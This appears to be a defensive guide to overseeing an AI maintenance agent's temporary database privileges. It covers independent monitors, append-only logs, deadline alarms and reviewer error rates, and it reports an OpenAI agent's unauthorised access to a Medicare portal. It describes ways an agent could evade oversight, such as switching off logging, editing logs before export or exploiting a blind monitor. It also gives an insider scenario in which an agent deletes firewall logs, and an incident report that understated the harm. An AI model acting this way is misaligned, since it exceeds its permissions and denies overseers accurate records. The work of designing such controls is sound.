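The issuer enforces the block by refusing the next maintenance grant until the engineer has resolved every blocking item. A check that doesn't finish should also block the grant; otherwise, a broken checker would let every later window open unchecked. The engineer has almost 22 hours before 02:00. An urgent security update can still run under a separate grant while the other eleven tasks stay on hold.

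## Who should watch the elevated role, and how independently?

The shop's check at 04:05 relies partly on records that the maintenance agent may have been able to change. If the agent turned off query logging at 02:20, the database has no record of what the agent did next. An independent monitor is a person or system that watches the elevated role but can't be altered, silenced or instructed by it. A monitor's independence depends largely on the role's permissions, so the shop can check for independence before the window opens.

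### Four tests of independence

The shop can run these tests on a copy of its systems, using the same role as the agent.

| Subject | What the role must be unable to do | How the shop can arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Edit, delete or switch off the records | The database sends each entry to separate storage that only accepts additions, and the role can't change logging settings |
| Monitor | Change its rules, stop it or redirect its alarms | The monitor runs on another machine under its own identity |
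| Extensions | Approve more time or wider permissions for itself | The issuer requires a decision from outside the agent's chain of requests |
| Account of events | Supply the only description of what happened | The monitor compares the agent's report with other systems' records |

Security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) advise on all four in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the US agencies involved, announced the document's release on 1 May.

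An invented scenario in the guidance shows why the logs need protection. A company gives an agent broad write access so it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person reviews it.

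Copying the logs elsewhere in batches leaves new entries briefly unprotected. If the database sends its log once a minute, a role that can edit the local copy could change or delete up to a minute's entries before they are sent. Numbering the entries helps reveal deletions, because a jump from 4,115 to 4,117 shows that one is missing.

The agencies also want limits that agents can't override. Running the monitor on a separate machine isn't enough if its alarms go through a mail system that the elevated role administers.

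The guidance would prohibit agents from extending their own privileges. It also leaves system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. The shop should apply a similar rule to its staff, so that an engineer who adds a late job at 03:55 doesn't also approve the extra time for it. If only one engineer is on call, the shop could set a policy in advance of allowing one 15-minute extension and making other work wait.

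The agencies recommend several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs. Those logs have to show who asked for each action as well as which agent carried it out. Otherwise, the actions of a confused deputy, an agent tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them, look legitimate.

### What to record

| Event | Details to keep | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
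| Request | Agent, operations, tables, reason and period | Issuer |
| Approval or refusal | Who decided, under which policy, and the absolute limit | Issuer |
| New or renewed credential | Holder, grant and expiry time | Issuer |
| Extension | New end time, reason and approver | Issuer |
| New job | Submitter, contents, creation time and grant | Task queue |
| Action or refused action | Exact operation, target, grant and result | Database |
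| End of the grant | Time, and whether it expired, the agent released it or somebody revoked it | Issuer |
| Confirmed removal | Time at which the database refused the old credential | Monitor |

Each record should include the grant's identifier, so that an investigator can trace a deletion back to the job, the submitter and the approval. Investigators can also use each job's origin to spot signs of a prolonged queue, such as jobs created after the approval. The agent's transcript is useful extra evidence about why it acted, but none of the records in the table should depend on it.

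The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long reasoning and repeated context make logs large and hard to search. Records of the events above are short by comparison, so the shop could keep them for a year and the full transcripts for a month. It could restrict access to both because a logged query may contain customer details.

### When an expected event is missing

Most alarms respond to something that happens, but a role that fails to end may produce no event at all. If the agent sits idle at 04:30 with a working credential, a monitor that looks only for forbidden actions will find nothing wrong. The monitor should therefore set a deadline for confirmed removal as soon as the issuer approves the grant:

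alarm time = absolute limit + longest expected revocation delay + clock allowance

If revocation can take three minutes and the clocks may differ by two minutes, the alarm time for a grant ending at 04:00 is 04:05. If an engineer revokes the grant early, at 02:40, the alarm time changes to 02:45.

A missing confirmation doesn't prove that the role is still active. The issuer may have crashed, or its message to the monitor may have been lost. Someone still has to find the cause, because a fault that loses messages could later hide an active role. The issuer's record that the grant ended is not enough to cancel the alarm, since the database may still accept a copy of the credential.

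The monitor should also look for the opposite mismatch, where the database shows an elevated session but the issuer has no approval for it. That suggests somebody has bypassed the issuer.

#### When the monitor stops

If the monitor fails at 02:20 and the grant continues, the agent could work unobserved for an hour and forty minutes. The issuer can prevent this by renewing the agent's lease only if it has recently received a signal from the monitor.

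Suppose the issuer grants fifteen-minute leases and renews them only if the monitor has sent a signal within the last minute. In the worst case, the monitor fails just after sending a signal, and the issuer renews the lease almost a minute later. The agent then works unsupervised for nearly 16 minutes, enough for about 640 actions at 40 a minute. Five-minute leases would reduce this to nearly six minutes and about 240 actions. The issuer could instead revoke the grant as soon as the signals stop, but then one lost message would interrupt the work.

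A monitoring program can keep signaling that it is running after it has stopped receiving the logs. To catch this, the shop could have a test account make a harmless request each minute that the database is supposed to refuse. The monitor would send its signal only after receiving the log entry for that refusal, so each signal would confirm that refusals are still being logged and still reaching the monitor.

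This rule makes maintenance depend on the monitor. A faulty monitor could stop an urgent update, and a half-finished database change would still need time to complete or reverse. A standby monitor would reduce the number of interruptions. If the agent carried on after a monitor failed, the shop would be relying on it when nobody could check it. That is a reason to end the grant even though most monitor failures will have an innocent cause. Ending it is also consistent with the Five Eyes guidance, which recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person by default.

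### What official texts require

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. Control AC-2(2), reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires systems to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period. NIST contrasts this with removal at the administrator's convenience. The control is in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems.

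NIST lets each organisation set the length of the period. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for government use, allows no more than 96 hours from last use, according to Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)*. That limit is 48 times as long as the shop's window, and each use restarts the clock. The shop could therefore meet the requirement with a permanently active account if the agent used it every night.

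The control also covers accounts, but the shop's agent keeps its ordinary account and temporarily gains a role. To get the same protection, the shop has to apply the expiry rule to the role.

Another control, AC-2(1), supports the event record. NIST's discussion of it, also on STIG Viewer, describes automatic notices when somebody creates, enables, modifies, disables or removes an account, and reports of unusual use. Nobody gets a removal notice if the removal doesn't happen, so the shop still needs the deadline alarm.

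The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* reproduces NIST's advice that approvers, such as the system's owner, give extra scrutiny to requests for administrative privileges. This supports the test on extensions, since an agent that approved its own request would remove that scrutiny. NIST also lists temporary accounts among the types that organisations may want to prohibit because of their higher risk.

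SP 800-53 covers separation of duties (AC-5), logging of privileged functions (AC-6(9)) and protection of audit records (AU-9) in separate controls.

The Five Eyes guidance is more specific about agents, recommending just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, regular audits of privilege changes, and immediate removal of elevated rights when the work ends. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt agents.

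However, the guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with giving an agent administrator rights on a production database. A cautious organisation might let the agent do the eight maintenance tasks that only read the database and have an engineer do the four that change it.

More detailed standards may follow. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that in 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents.

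### People, fixed rules and models

A person can recognise that a deletion makes no sense even if every rule allows it. But the Five Eyes agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can follow, and reviewers may become less careful after many prompts, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The shop should therefore save its engineer's attention for extensions, irreversible changes and alarms.

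Fixed rules work well for enforcing the time limit and the list of permitted tables. They are fast and consistent, and text in a job description can't change how they apply. But they catch only what somebody anticipated. For example, a rule that allows deletions from the orders table won't detect that the agent is deleting the wrong orders.

A language model can compare an action with a task written in ordinary language. It might detect, for example, that changing a customer's address has nothing to do with speeding up a report. But it can make mistakes, and the text it reads may contain planted instructions.

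Limiting what the reviewing model reads can reduce that risk. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results from its tools, so the agent can't sway the decision with a persuasive explanation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the permission system that includes this reviewer missed 81% of out-of-scope actions in a stress test. Anthropic reports a 17% miss rate on production traffic, but the workloads differ because the stress test used deliberately ambiguous requests. The 81% also includes file edits that the system never sends to the reviewer. The reviewer missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did evaluate.

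The three methods can work in sequence. Fixed rules deal with clear cases, a model reviews the rest, and a person investigates the alarms. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends layers of automated checks, with human review alongside automated log analysis. It also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run.

### Forty false alarms a night

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when out-of-scope actions are rare. The shop's agent makes about 120 tool calls a night, but a larger company's agents might carry out 2,000 actions. Suppose two of these are out of scope, and the monitor catches 80% of such actions but also flags 2% of legitimate ones:

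true alarms = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

false alarms = 1,998 × 0.02 ≈ 40

Only about one alarm in 26 is genuine. At five minutes each, an engineer needs nearly three and a half hours to check the night's alarms, longer than the maintenance window. After a few weeks, the engineer may start dismissing them without looking. The monitor also misses an average of 0.4 out-of-scope actions a night, or about twelve a month.

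Catching more of the bad actions barely changes the share of alarms that are genuine. Even if the monitor caught both bad actions every night, that share would stay below 5%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it from about 4% to 7%.

A narrow task list helps more because it reduces the number of actions the monitor has to judge. Suppose the approved list specifies the exact operations and tables, and a fixed rule clears the 1,900 of the 2,000 actions that match the list. The monitor then reviews the other 100, which include the two out-of-scope actions.

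| Arrangement | Actions the monitor reviews | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad role | 2,000 | 1.6 | 40 | 4% |
| Narrow task list | 100 | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| Narrow task list, but 10% false alarms on the remaining actions | 100 | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |
| Broad role, with Anthropic's production rates | 2,000 | 1.7 | 8 | 17% |

The third row is there because the remaining 100 actions are probably harder to judge than the ones the rule cleared. Even in that row, the engineer has about 11 or 12 alarms to check instead of 42. The last row uses the rates that Ji and colleagues cite from Anthropic, 17% missed and 0.4% false alarms. Those rates may not apply to database maintenance.

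The improvement depends on the list excluding both out-of-scope actions. If an entry is as broad as "change the orders table", the rule may clear a harmful change before it reaches the monitor. A precise list takes more work to write, and somebody has to update it when the maintenance changes.

#### Does a second monitor help?

A second monitor with the same error rates can reduce missed actions only if the two make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss an out-of-scope action is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Two copies of the same model reading the same text may miss the same actions, which could keep the rate close to 20%.

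The company also has to decide what happens when the monitors disagree. If either can raise an alarm, they catch 96% of out-of-scope actions but produce about 79 false alarms a night. If both must agree, they produce less than one false alarm a night but catch only 64% of out-of-scope actions. The company could reasonably let either monitor block an irreversible deletion, but require both to agree before waking someone about a change that can wait until morning.

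### A breach that took eight weeks to notice

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health scheme. OpenAI didn't find out until August. The model was an experimental internal one without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and it didn't hold a temporary elevated role. But the case shows how long an unauthorised action can go unnoticed when nobody reviews the records promptly.

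Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching spending on medicines. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then gained access to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* adds that the portal had also refused the agent certain information. An alarm triggered by repeated refusals might have alerted someone before the breach.

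Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. OpenAI was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It evidently had enough records to identify the breach, so the delay came from not checking them sooner. The Delinea survey found that many organisations are slow to notice such problems.

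#### An alarm that nobody reads

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it during a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. An alarm at the shop should therefore phone the on-call engineer, and then someone else if the engineer doesn't answer.

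The email also shows the danger of relying on a single account of an incident. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. Further investigation may explain the change. Anyone relying only on the email would have had no reason to replace those credentials.

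OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing and raises an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. According to Infobae, Kwon said this had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another instance of improper access within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the account is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that live alarms can greatly shorten the delay.

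Australia plans to require AI companies to report immediately when a model acts outside their control. The government's announcement doesn't give deadlines or penalties, or define what counts as losing control. Companies can report only what they notice, so the requirement will work only if they also monitor their agents.
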